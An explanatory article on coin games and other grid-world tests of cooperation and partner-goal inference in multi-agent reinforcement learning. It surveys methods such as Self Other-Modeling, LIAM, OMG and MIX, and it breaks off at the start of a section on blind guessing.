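# Coin games and related grid-world tests of cooperation and goal inference in reinforcement learning

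## Grid worlds, shared rewards and hidden goals

Coin games are small computer games that researchers use to study how learning programs behave towards one another. Two agents (programs that choose actions and receive rewards) move around a grid and pick up coloured coins, and each agent's reward depends partly on what the other picks up. The games are used in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment.

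In one coin game, two agents share a board of eight squares by eight with twelve coins on it: four orange, four cyan and four red. One agent's target colour is orange and the other's is cyan, and neither can observe the other's target. They take turns, making ten moves each, and collect a coin by stepping on it. At the end both get the same reward, which rises with the number of orange and cyan coins the pair collected and falls with the number of red ones. The orange agent can do fairly well by collecting only orange coins. It would do better if it also took the cyan coins near its path, but the board doesn't show that cyan coins raise the reward and red ones lower it. The only clue is how the other agent moves. If that agent walks past a red coin to reach a cyan one, its target is probably cyan.

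Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) built this game for *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* to test whether an agent can pick up that clue. The secret colour is a hidden goal, meaning information that determines what an agent earns and that its partner (the other agent in the game, friend or rival) cannot see. Goal inference means estimating a partner's hidden goal from its moves.

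### Markov games, policies and returns

Such a game is usually described mathematically as a Markov game, also called a stochastic game. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, define the two-player case by a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function and a reward function for each player. On the coin board, a state records where both agents stand and which coins remain. The actions are up, down, left, right and pass. The transition function gives the probability of each possible next state from the current state and both players' actions, and the reward functions give each player's points from the same information. "Markov" means that these probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and actions, not on how the game reached that state. To fit this definition, secret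 colours must be part of the state, with each agent observing only its own.

A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its action from what it observes. It normally gives a probability for each action rather than one fixed move, and in the work on coin games it is usually a neural network whose weights change during training. The return is the total reward that an agent receives in an episode, that is, in one play of the game from start to finish. Later rewards often count for less:

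R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Raileanu and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so a reward ten steps away is multiplied by about 0.90.

Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* brought this description into reinforcement learning in 1994. The older single-agent theory treats everything outside the agent as an environment with fixed behaviour, which is wrong when the environment contains another agent that adapts. Littman's test was also a small grid world, a two-player game of soccer on a four-by-five board in which the players' interests were exactly opposed. One player trained against another of the same design, using ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action. It won 99.5% of its games against a random player and 76.3% against a hand-written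 one. Littman then froze its policy and trained a challenger to beat it, and it won no games against that challenger. Q-learning produces a policy without randomness, and in this game every predictable attack has a perfect defence. Players trained with Littman's own method, which prepares for the worst possible opponent, still won 35% to 37.5% of their games against challengers trained to beat them. A score in a multi-agent game is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the opponent.

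### Self-play and cross-play

The same problem arises when the agents are on the same team. In self-play, an agent plays with a copy of itself or with the agent it trained with, while in cross-play it plays with an agent that trained separately. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to compare the two. A researcher runs the same training algorithm several times from different random starting points and records the score of every pairing of the resulting agents in a square table. The average along the diagonal is the self-play score, and the average of all the other cells is the cross-play score. A large gap between them means that the agents rely on conventions specific to their own training run.

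*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which two players each choose one of ten levers without communicating. Nine levers are worth 1 point and one is worth 0.9, but the players score only if they choose the same lever. Agents trained together through self-play settle on one of the nine 1-point levers and score 1 every time. Which one they settle on varies by chance between training runs, so agents from separate runs match only about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. A player paired with a stranger should choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that stands out, but agents trained to maximize their self-play score never learn to do this.

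Pairing agents trained from different random starts is a weak substitute for pairing agents from different laboratories. Wolski and colleagues varied the code-level details of one coordination algorithm and found almost no extra loss. Agents from the same implementation scored 4.89 together on average, and agents from different implementations scored 4.85. This is reassuring about tests that vary only the random start, though they tried one algorithm in one game.

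### Shared, opposed and mixed interests

Games differ in how far the players' interests agree. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a range from zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, to fully cooperative games, where the players share a reward. Mixed-motive games fall between the two, because the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) uses football as an example. Teammates who care only about winning play a cooperative game among themselves. If each player also receives a bonus for every goal they score, the game becomes mixed-motive, because players then have a reason to shoot when a pass would be better for the team.

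Most two-player games leave some room for cooperation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) points out that games of pure conflict are rare in a standard classification of simple games, although research on multi-agent learning had tended to focus on them.

A social dilemma is a mixed-motive game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, yet all do worse if all do so. The best-known case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the version that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor invites two suspects in separate cells to confess against each other. Silence counts as cooperating with the accomplice and confession as defecting. With the payoffs that Lee and colleagues use, where higher is better and the row player's payoff comes first, the one-shot game looks like this:

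| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner cooperates, a player gets 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the partner defects, the player gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defecting is better either way, so two players who each follow their own interest get 1 apiece when they could have had 3. The same dilemma arises with any payoffs that satisfy T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect alone (5), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (1) and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (0).

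Lerer and Peysakhovich extend the idea to Markov games. They call policies cooperative if they maximise the sum of both players' returns. In the table, that is mutual cooperation, with a total of 6 against 5 or 2. A game is a social dilemma if no pair of cooperative policies is an equilibrium, where neither player would gain by switching alone. The definition has to be this general because no single action in a grid world counts as cooperating. An agent can only take steps, such as left or right, and whether it is cooperating shows over a whole sequence of them.

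Researchers who work on these games sometimes use "social learning" loosely to mean learning with, about and from other agents. An agent learns with others when its partners are also changing their policies, so a move that worked earlier may later fail. It learns about others when it estimates their goals, as the orange agent must. It learns from others when it acquires a skill or knowledge by watching an agent that already has it. Coin games mostly test learning with and about others.

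### Why researchers use grids, and what MazeBase is

A grid world is a game on a board of squares where time passes in steps and each agent has a few possible actions. It takes little compute to run, which matters because reinforcement learning needs many episodes. Every move is recorded, so a researcher can check which coin an agent passed over and at what step. The payoffs are easy to change because they are only a few lines of code. *Fairness over Equality* (2026), for instance, made a coin game unequal by changing a 2-point penalty to 3 points for one agent and 1 for the other.

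Raileanu and colleagues built their games in MazeBase, an open-source environment that Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues (2015), in *MazeBase*, had released for simple two-dimensional games. Each square of a MazeBase board is empty or holds one or more items:

- Blocks stop the agent, and water lets it through at a cost.
- Pushable blocks move when an agent next to them pushes.
- A switch cycles through several colours, and a door opens only when its switch shows the matching colour.
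- Goals are squares to reach, and corner markers show where the board ends.
- "Info" items have no place on the board and carry instructions, such as which goal to visit.

The environment generates a new layout for each game, so an agent cannot memorise a map. The agent gets neither the rules nor a simulator for trying out moves in advance, so it has to learn through play that water reduces its score. Researchers can set the size of the board and the share of blocks and water, and can start training on easy boards before moving on to harder ones.

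MazeBase describes a board in words instead of pixels, so the network doesn't have to recognise images. Each item gets a short description, such as a blue switch at (+3, 0). The coordinates are relative to the agent's own square, so they change whenever the agent moves. Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried several ways of converting these descriptions into numbers for the network. In the simplest, every combination of a word and a square has its own entry in a long list, which is 1 if the word applies to that square and 0 if not. In another, each word and each location has a learned list of 50 numbers, and the input for a red door is the sum of the list for "red door" and the list for its position. Raileanu and colleagues used a "few-hot" vector, similar to the simplest conversion, which is all zeros except for ones marking where the objects and the two agents are. For the coin board, this vector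 has 384 entries, or six per square.

MazeBase came with ten single-agent games. According to PyPI's *MazeBase* page, one agent is still the default, but a game can hold several, and the program chooses which of them acts next. In two of the original games, the agent had instructions about which goals to visit or avoid. All the networks did poorly on these, and on inspection they appeared to be visiting every goal blindly. An agent on a coin board could likewise collect whatever coins are nearby, and Raileanu and colleagues added the penalty for third-colour coins to discourage this.

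It is harder to say how far results from a grid carry over to other settings. In one encouraging case, Sukhbaatar and colleagues imitated small battles from the video game StarCraft in MazeBase, trained a network there, and then tested it in the real game. It won 65% of two-against-two fights, compared with 80% for the same kind of network trained in StarCraft itself, and 96% compared with 100% in a simple hit-and-run fight. But they had designed those grids to resemble StarCraft, down to firing ranges and reload times. The result lends little support to the coin games, because nobody designed their boards to resemble a particular outside situation.

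Researchers have since moved to newer software. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (McDonald and Gonzalez, 2026) lists MazeBase among earlier single-agent frameworks and compares half a dozen later grid libraries, some of which run on graphics processors for speed. It finds that there are still fewer mature tools for multi-agent work than for single-agent work.

### Two games called "the coin game"

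Two different games are called "the coin game", and papers often do not say which one they mean. The game described at the start of this section, with secret colours, is the hidden-colour coin game. Lerer and Peysakhovich built the other game, in which both agents' colours are public. They call it Coins, but it is best called the dilemma coin game. Each agent gains a point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the partner's colour, the partner loses 2 points. Lee and colleagues' "Coin Game" and the "Coins" in *Fairness over Equality* are both the dilemma version.

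Raileanu and colleagues also built a recipe game, with rival agents, and a door game, in which the partners need different roles.

| Game | Public | Hidden | Conflict of interest | What success shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-colour coin game | Board and all moves | Each agent's target colour | None; the reward is shared | An agent has worked out its partner's colour and collects for both |
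| Dilemma coin game | Board, all moves and both colours | No goal, only how the partner will act | Each agent gains by taking the other's coins | The agents leave each other's coins alone although taking them pays |
| Recipe game | Board and all moves | Each agent's recipe | Both need the same scarce items | An agent completes its recipe before its rival does |
| Door game | Board and all moves | Each agent's goal | None; the reward is shared | One agent holds open the door that the other needs |

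Confusing the two coin games can reverse the interpretation of a result. A common measure in both is the own-colour rate, the share of an agent's collected coins that match its own colour. In the dilemma coin game, full cooperation means a rate of 100%. In the hidden-colour coin game, the best policy collects, on average, as many coins of the partner's colour as of the agent's own, so the ideal rate is about 50%, and an agent at 100% has made no use of its partner's goal.

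## How an agent infers a partner's goal from its moves

Every move in the hidden-colour coin game carries a little evidence about the target colour of the agent that made it. Bayes' rule is the standard way to add that evidence up. The calculation starts from a prior, a probability for each possible goal before anyone has moved. After each move, it multiplies the probability of every goal by the likelihood of the move, which is the chance that an agent with that goal would have moved that way. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to 1 again:

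new belief in g = (old belief in g × likelihood of the move under g) ÷ (the same product summed over all goals)

Suppose a partner's colour is equally likely to be orange, cyan or red, and the partner steps towards a cyan coin. An agent looking for cyan would take that step with probability 0.6, and an agent looking for orange or red would take it with probability 0.2. If the partner then makes two more moves of the same kind, the beliefs change like this:

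| Moves seen | Orange | Cyan | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

Three moves are enough here only because each is three times as likely under cyan as under either alternative. A step that brings the partner equally close to a cyan coin and a red one does not change the relative odds of those two colours. If the third move is instead towards a red coin, and is three times as likely under red as under either alternative, the belief in cyan falls from 0.82 to 0.69. An agent that can rule out its own colour has only two candidates left, so it becomes confident faster, with a belief in cyan of 0.75, 0.90 and 0.96 after one, two and three moves. It also loses little while it is unsure, because it can collect its own colour in the meantime.

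Inferring an agent's likely goal from its actions is called inverse planning, because it reverses the reasoning of a planner, who starts from a goal and works out actions. The term comes from *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), by the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum. According to *Opponent Modeling based on Subgoal Inference* (Yu, Jiang and Lu, 2024), Baker and colleagues framed goal recognition in terms of a Markov decision process, the one-player version of a Markov game, and used Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each goal on a predefined list.

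Some later work with neural networks uses almost the same rule. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) presents HOP, a method that multiplies the belief in each goal by the probability of the partner's last action under that goal, then rescales. A partner may switch goals partway through a game, so HOP works on two timescales. It updates the belief from the partner's latest moves within an episode and uses past episodes to set the prior for the next one.

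The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to supply the probability of each move under each goal, here 0.6 and 0.2.

### Using one's own policy as the model

Raileanu and colleagues took those probabilities from the agent's own policy. In their method, Self Other-Modeling (SOM), an agent looks for the goal that would have led it to move as its partner did.

The agent has one neural network with three inputs: the board as seen from its own square, its own goal, and its current estimate of the partner's goal. The network's outputs are a probability for each action and a forecast of the return. A goal is a short list of numbers with one entry per possibility, so cyan might be (0, 1, 0). To simulate the partner, the agent runs the same network with the two goals swapped and the board seen from the partner's square:

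- **Acting:** f(board from own square, own goal, estimated partner goal)
- **Simulating the partner:** f(board from partner's square, estimated partner goal, own goal)

An episode then goes as follows.

1. Before the first move, the agent gives every possible partner goal the same weight, which is one third each in the coin game.
2. On its own turn, it takes the goal with the largest weight, feeds it to the network as if it were certain, and draws an action from the resulting probabilities.
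3. When the partner moves, the agent runs the swapped network and reads off the probability of the action that the partner actually took.
4. It converts that probability into a loss, the negative logarithm. An action that the network had given a probability of 0.2 costs 1.61, and one at 0.6 costs 0.51.
5. It calculates which small change in the goal estimate would reduce the loss, and makes that change. In most of the experiments, it does this ten times per observed move with a step size of 0.1.
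6. After the last move, the reward from the game updates the weights of the network.

Step 5 adjusts one of the network's inputs while holding the weights fixed, the reverse of ordinary training. The weights change only in step 6, through asynchronous advantage actor-critic (A3C), a reinforcement learning method that runs several copies of the game in parallel and makes actions more likely if they turned out better than the network predicted.

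There is a technical obstacle in step 5. Gradient steps need a quantity that can change by small amounts, and a target colour is either cyan or it isn't. SOM gets round this with a device called Gumbel-softmax. If pᵢ is the current weight of colour i, nᵢ is random noise and τ is a "temperature" setting, the device computes

yᵢ = exp((log pᵢ + nᵢ) / τ) ÷ Σⱼ exp((log pⱼ + nⱼ) / τ)

At a low temperature the result is close to a definite choice, such as (0.02, 0.97, 0.01), and over many draws each colour gets the largest value about as often as its weight implies. The result still varies smoothly with the weights, so the agent can calculate in which direction to adjust them. The resulting gradients are slightly biased but not very noisy.

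The network is an LSTM, a common type of recurrent network that keeps a memory of earlier moves. Ten passes would advance that memory ten times for a single real move, so the agent saves the memory before the first pass and restores it before each of the others. Ten passes seem to be enough, since going from ten to twenty improved performance in the coin game by less than 0.45%, compared with 6.9% for going from one to five.

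SOM resembles inverse planning but doesn't apply Bayes' rule. It searches for a goal that fits the partner's moves, and its weights may not behave like the probabilities in the table above. Step 2 also discards the uncertainty in those weights. An agent with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 feeds its network the same estimate as an agent with weights of 0.93, 0.04 and 0.03, although the less certain agent would do better to stick to its own colour for another move or two. The swap is also a simplification, because it gives the simulated partner the agent's true goal, which the real partner is still guessing.

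A SOM agent is never given its partner's true colour, even in training, so it is slow at first to learn to infer it. A new network moves more or less at random whatever its goal, so running it with swapped inputs reveals nothing about the partner. The estimate can become useful only once the agents have learned to go for their own colours, which they can do without knowing anything about each other. Raileanu and colleagues also report that SOM takes longer to train than the alternatives because it calculates gradients at every move.

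### The comparison agents

SOM could score well for reasons other than its goal estimate, so Raileanu and colleagues trained four comparison agents with the same kind of network, including its memory, and the same learning method.

| Agent | What it has to go on | What a comparison with SOM tests |
|---|---|---|
| True-goal agent (TOG) | The board, its own goal and the partner's true goal | How much SOM loses by having to guess |
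| No-model agent (NOM) | The board and its own goal | Whether modelling the partner helps at all |
| Integrated policy predictor (IPP) | The same as the no-model agent, plus an extra output layer that learns to predict the partner's next action | Whether practice at predicting moves is enough |
| Separate policy predictor (SPP) | The same again, but a second network makes the prediction and passes its internal state to the policy | Whether a dedicated move predictor is enough |

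SPP adapts a design from *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (He He and colleagues, 2016), which relied on hand-made descriptions of the opponent. Raileanu and colleagues left out those descriptions and switched to A3C, so they tested an approximation of the older method.

The no-model agent sees every move and has a memory, so in principle it could learn to infer the partner's colour from the moves without a separate component for doing so. IPP and SPP also get direct feedback on whether they predicted the partner correctly. SOM outscored all three in every game, which supports the idea that an explicit goal estimate helps, at least with networks of this size (64 hidden units in the coin and recipe games and 128 in the door game).

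Predicting moves does help in other games. Hernandez-Leal, Kartal and Taylor (2019), in *Agent Modeling as Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added a move-predicting output to an A3C agent, much as in IPP. One of their tests was a grid game in which two agents grip an object from its left and right sides and can carry it only when both choose the same direction. The teammate followed a fixed program, either a hesitant one that drifted towards the object and then the goal or a stubborn one that preferred a particular path. Agents that learned to predict the other agent's moves earned more reward than plain A3C agents, both in this game and in a small two-player version of the video game Bomberman. An agent in the carrying task needs to know its teammate's next move, but in the coin game it needs to know the reason for the move, which can be unclear because a step to the left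 can serve any of three colours.

### What SOM takes for granted

SOM needs a complete list of possible goals. The list contains three colours in the coin game, four recipes in the recipe game and five doors in the door game, and the inference step only assigns weights to the goals on it. *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues, 2026) objects that many environments provide no such list.

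SOM also relies on the partner behaving as the agent would in its place. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues point out that this suits agents with the same set of goals and similar abilities. Otherwise, the likelihoods are wrong. Suppose a partner that wants cyan habitually picks up any coin one step away. An agent without that habit would mistake a few detours to red coins for a search for red. Raileanu and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and left play with unfamiliar partners to future work.

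Finally, both agents have to see the whole board. The agent can construct its partner's view by swapping the two agents' roles, because the views are otherwise the same. If either agent could see a coin that the other could not, the swap would give the wrong input.

Several later methods drop one or more of these assumptions and learn a model of the partner from recorded play instead of reusing the agent's own policy. Most papers in this area use the term "opponent modelling", even when the other agent is a teammate.

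### Unfamiliar partners

*Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), by Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues, took the opposite approach to *Modeling Others using Oneself*, which appeared at about the same time. It introduced the ToMnet, a network that watches other agents and predicts what they will do. The name refers to theory of mind, the human ability to attribute goals and beliefs to others. The ToMnet uses meta-learning, or learning to learn. It trains on many different agents so that it can start with good general expectations about a new one and refine them after a little observation. It summarises an agent in an embedding, a list of numbers that the network learns to use as a description. According to Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues, each agent has two embeddings, one for its lasting character and one for its current state of mind.

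The predictions come from data about other agents, so those agents need not resemble the observer. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained the ToMnet on several "species" of reinforcement learning agent and found that its embeddings captured the main differences between them. It could also predict the behavior of agents with false beliefs. For example, an agent with a limited view may walk to where an object used to be, so predicting its moves requires tracking what it believes instead of what is true. Such cases don't arise in SOM, because both of its agents see everything.

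The ToMnet observes other agents rather than playing, and good predictions don't necessarily lead to good play. It also needs observations of the agent it models, which aren't always available during a game.

### Partners out of sight

Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, addressed that problem with Local Information Agent Modelling (LIAM). While playing, a LIAM agent uses only its own observations and its own past actions. In training it has access to more. A recurrent network called the encoder compresses the agent's own history into an embedding, and a second network, the decoder, tries to reconstruct from the embedding what the partner saw and did at that moment. The loss at each step is

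(reconstructed observation − true observation)² − log(probability given to the partner's true action)

After training, the decoder is no longer needed. The policy receives the agent's current view and the embedding, which summarizes what the partner is probably seeing and doing. LIAM doesn't require a list of possible goals or assume that the partner acts as the agent would. But unlike SOM, it needs full records of its partners during training.

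In one of the test games, which nearly reverses the hidden-colour coin game, each of two agents must reach a landmark of its own colour but can see only the other's colour. The two can exchange short messages, so a LIAM agent has to infer its own colour from its partner's reactions. After ten steps the decoder identified that colour, and the partner's action, more than 90% of the time. In one episode the agent's colour was red, but by step 7 the reconstruction indicated blue and the agent set off towards the blue landmark. After about ten message exchanges the reconstruction changed to red, and the agent turned round.

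Papoudakis and colleagues also used Level-Based Foraging, a grid world commonly used for this kind of work. Agents and pieces of food each have a level. An agent next to a piece of food can try to pick it up, and the attempt succeeds if the combined level of the agents taking part is at least the food's level. The reward for a piece of food is its level divided by the total level of all the food on the board. If the pieces have levels 1, 2, 2 and 3, an agent that collects a level-2 piece alone gets 2/8 = 0.25. Agents that collect food together split the reward, and in one common version each agent's share is proportional to its level. With the same food on the board, agents of levels 1 and 2 that collect the level-3 piece together would get 0.125 and 0.25.

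This makes Level-Based Foraging a mixed-motive game. Each agent wants the small pieces for itself but needs help with the large ones. An agent has to infer which piece its partner is heading for, rather than a secret colour, and whether the partner would help lift a large one.

In LIAM's version, two agents shared a 20 × 20 board with four pieces of food for at most 50 steps. The learning agent could see four squares in each direction, while its partner, which followed one of ten ready-made policies, saw everything. Papoudakis and colleagues compared LIAM with an agent that had the partner's full record during play and one that had no model of the partner. These served much the same purpose as the true-goal and no-model agents. In all three games, LIAM's returns were closer to those of the fully informed agent than to those of the agent without a model. LIAM reconstructed the partner's actions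 less accurately in foraging than in the colour game, as expected when the partner is often out of view. If the partner's actions never affect what the agent observes, the embedding can describe only an average partner, however long the agent trains.

### Goals without a list

LIAM estimates what the partner is doing now. Yu and colleagues argue that this is short-sighted, and that an agent should predict where its partner will be several steps later. On a grid, a partner that starts at (0, 0) can reach (2, 2) by six different four-move routes. An agent predicting the partner's moves has to choose among the six, but they all end at the same square.

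Their method, Opponent Modeling based on subGoals (OMG), treats a future state of the game as the partner's subgoal. This removes the need for a list, because any state can serve. During play, a network infers the subgoal from the moves so far and passes it to the agent's policy. For training, OMG looks back over completed games and chooses one of the next H states as the subgoal that the network should have inferred. There are two ways to choose:

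- **Optimistic:** the state that is best for the learning agent, by its own estimate of future reward. Yu and colleagues recommend this for cooperative games.
- **Conservative:** the state that is worst for the learning agent. They recommend this when interests partly conflict.

Both rules are odd definitions of a goal because they rank the states on the partner's path by their value to the agent, regardless of what the partner wants. OMG is best understood as a forecast of how the partner's play may make the game go better or worse for the agent.

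Even so, the forecast helped. In a foraging game on an 8 × 8 board, OMG agents scored about the same as agents that modelled actions but finished in fewer steps, because they wasted less time on food that the partner was about to take. OMG agents scored higher in a predator-prey game, and the optimistic version won more often with unfamiliar teammates in small StarCraft II battles. With a horizon of H = 1, OMG amounts to predicting actions, and with H = 10 it could skip over important states and did worse.

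Yu and colleagues also checked how often the partner later passed through the inferred state. The rate rose during training but stayed below a fifth. Some misses are unavoidable, since an agent that acts on a forecast may change what its partner does next. Still, the low rate means that a better score is weak evidence that an agent has correctly identified where its partner is going.

### Choosing what to predict

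By 2024, then, researchers had tried the partner's goal, its next action, its current view and its future position, each as the one thing to infer. Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues argue that no single choice suits every game. In rock-paper-scissors the opponent's next action is all that matters. A chess player also needs to anticipate positions many moves ahead. Their method from May 2026, Mixer of Intention eXperts (MIX), learns four predictions at once and lets training determine how much to use each one:

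- the partner's next action
- what the partner currently observes
- the state of the game a step or two later
- the agent's own total reward over the next few steps

Including the agent's own reward in the description of its partner is new. The agent's future reward depends partly on what the partner is about to do, and the description can leave out details of the partner that don't affect that reward.

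Each prediction has its own recurrent encoder and decoder. The encoder reads only the agent's observations and past actions, and MIX uses the decoder only in training. Three of the encoders learn by reducing the squared error of their predictions. The reward encoder instead learns to produce an embedding that distinguishes the reward that followed a given moment in the game from the rewards that followed other moments. In a predator-prey test, this worked noticeably better than reducing the squared error.

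MIX then converts the four embeddings to the same length and combines them number by number. For each position d in the list,

z(d) = w₁(d)e₁(d) + w₂(d)e₂(d) + w₃(d)e₃(d) + w₄(d)e₄(d)

where e₁ to e₄ are the converted embeddings and the four weights at each position add up to 1. A small gating network computes the weights afresh at every step. It trains together with the policy, on reward, while the encoders train only on their own predictions. An encoder can therefore go on improving at its task even when the policy has little use for it, and the gating network can reduce its weight.

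Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues ran Level-Based Foraging on a 9 × 9 board with two agents and five pieces of food, all fully visible. They trained sets of partners with three degrees of variety and tested each method on partners it had met in training and on new ones. With familiar partners, MIX did better than an agent without a model, an older method that predicts actions, and LIAM. OMG kept up with MIX only when the partners were fairly similar to one another. With new partners, OMG was slightly ahead in the least varied set, and MIX equalled or beat all the others in the rest.

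In their predator-prey game, the learning agent is the prey, yet it gains a point for touching exactly one of three predators and loses a point for touching several at once. It sees only nearby predators, so it has to judge whether the predator beside it is alone or about to be joined by another. MIX had its largest lead in this game, while OMG, which has to reconstruct the whole state from a partial view, did worse than the agent without a model when the predators were similar to one another. MIX's advantage over the agent without a model shrank but didn't disappear when the prey could see every predator, so MIX was evidently doing more than filling in missing positions.

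| | Level-Based Foraging | Predator-prey |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 20 million | 20 million |
| Training runs per result | 5 | 5, or 10 with new partners |
| Length of an episode | up to 50 steps | 100 steps |
| How far ahead MIX predicts the state | 1 step | 2 steps |
| How far ahead MIX predicts reward | 2 steps | 5 steps |
| Best single prediction | Own future reward | Own future reward |

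The scores appear as learning curves, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps. Across these two games, a simple form of poker and a football simulation, each of the four predictions generally accounted for between 10% and 45% of the influence on the combined embedding, and none was the most important in every game. In poker, where an opponent's hidden card decides the hand, the prediction of what the opponent observes did best.

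Several checks make it less likely that MIX outperforms other methods only because it is larger. In foraging, it beat a version with one encoder of the same total size, a version that joined the four embeddings end to end, and a version that could use only one embedding at each step. MIX also kept its lead when Odrowaz-Sypniewski and colleagues shrank its encoders to match the other methods. The extra computing time is modest. In predator-prey, MIX took 5.18 milliseconds per decision and 4.32 hours to train, compared with 1.83 milliseconds and 3.18 hours for the agent without a model. OMG took 8.49 hours to train, including a separate pre-training stage.

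The researchers tuned the underlying learning method on the agent without a model and used the same settings for all the agents, and they acknowledge that separate tuning could change the margins. The partners also had fixed policies, as in the tests of LIAM and OMG, whereas in the coin game both agents are learning, so the partner's habits change during training. None of these three methods was compared with SOM or tested on the hidden-colour coin game, so their results don't show how much they would improve on SOM there.

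### When a goal estimate helps

An agent that estimates its rival's goal may do well for some other reason. Petran and Edelkamp (2026), in *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, tested this by removing the estimate after training. Two agents competed for food on an 11 × 11 board, where each could see two or five squares around itself and could not see through walls. A network used what the learning agent had seen so far to produce a heatmap of the squares its rival was probably heading for. Once the rival reached a piece of food, that square became the training label for the moves leading up to it.

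Petran and Edelkamp had to pretrain the heatmap network on games between simple hand-written players. When they trained it from scratch alongside the policy, its early output was noise, the policy learned to ignore it, and training rarely recovered. SOM has no pretraining and faces the same problem early on, though the problem may be smaller with three colours than with 121 squares.

On a map with seven scattered pieces of food, an even split would give each agent 3.5. With a view of two squares and a stable training method, the agent with the heatmap collected 3.33 on average against the rival it had trained with, 0.64 more than an agent without one. When Petran and Edelkamp replaced the heatmap with zeros, the same agent's average fell to 2.23, well below that of the agent trained without a heatmap. With a view of five squares, the average fell only from 3.50 to 3.02. So the agent was using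 the estimate, and it relied on it more when it could see less.

With a less stable training method, however, the heatmap agent kept much of its lead even without the heatmap. At a view of five squares, for example, its advantage fell from 1.50 pieces to 0.84. Most of its gain came from smoother training rather than from knowing during a game where its rival was going. An agent with a partner model can therefore score higher because of how it learned.

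The heatmap's benefit also depended on the kind of rival. Against one that followed the learning agent around to deny it food, the heatmap added only 0.12 pieces with the narrow view and 0.02 with the wide one in the stable setting. Petran and Edelkamp argue that the agent has little to infer from a follower, whose target is the agent itself, while a forager's path reveals which food it is after. By this reasoning, inference should help in the hidden-colour coin game, since a target colour doesn't depend on what the other agent does. On a denser map, the heatmap added at most 0.23 pieces wherever the ordinary agent had also trained well, because losing one piece of food mattered little when another was close by.

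These figures come from three training runs per setting, and some differences are no larger than the variation between runs. Replacing the heatmap with zeros also gives the network an input unlike any it was trained on, so part of each drop may come from the unfamiliar input rather than from lost information.

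## The cooperative coin game with hidden colours

### The rules and the reward

In the hidden-colour coin game, two agents earn exactly the same reward, but each knows only half of what determines it. The eight-by-eight board holds four coins in each of three colours, and each agent has ten moves. At the end, Raileanu and colleagues give both agents

R = A² + B² − N²

Here A and B are the numbers of coins the pair collected in each of the two target colours, and N is the number they collected in the third colour. It makes no difference which agent picked up a coin. The formula assumes that the two target colours are different. In the examples below, they are again orange and cyan, and the third colour is red.

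The reward comes only at the end of the game, and the next game has new target colours, so the reward arrives too late to help an agent work out its partner's colour. If each coin were rewarded immediately, the orange agent could pick up one cyan coin, see the score rise and conclude that its partner's colour was cyan.

Some examples show how the formula works:

| Orange coins | Cyan coins | Red coins | Reward |
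|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 32 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The maximum score is 32. A pair that ignores colour and ends up with k coins of each colour scores k² + k² − k² = k². Six coins split evenly among the three colours therefore earn 4 points, whereas six coins of the target colours earn at least 18. The penalty makes indiscriminate collecting a poor strategy, although a pair that managed to clear the whole board would still get half the maximum.

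Because the counts are squared, collecting mostly one target colour scores higher than splitting evenly between the two. Six target coins are worth 20 points if four are orange and two are cyan, but only 18 if there are three of each. An agent should therefore sometimes prefer its partner's colour to its own. If the pair has one orange coin and three cyan ones, and there is time for one more, an orange coin would add 3 points and a cyan coin would add 7. Raileanu and colleagues describe the best strategy as collecting as many coins of the two target colours as possible and none of the third, which is nearly right but doesn't account for such cases.

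### Why the agents must be short of moves

Two agents that each collected all four coins of their own colour would earn the full 32 points while ignoring each other. The game tests inference only because ten moves are rarely enough to do this. Two squares picked at random on the board are a little over five steps apart on average. An agent that knows its partner's colour can usefully collect any of eight coins instead of four, so the nearest one is likely to be closer.

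Suppose the orange agent has three moves left. The nearest orange coin is six steps away, a cyan coin is two steps to the left and a red coin is two steps to the right. If the agent knows its partner is cyan, it goes left. Otherwise it has to guess or leave both coins.

The value of inferring a partner's colour depends on the size of the board and the length of the game. With 40 moves each, the agents could ignore each other and lose almost no reward, but with only three, a partner would hardly have time to reveal its colour.

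### What a blind guess is worth

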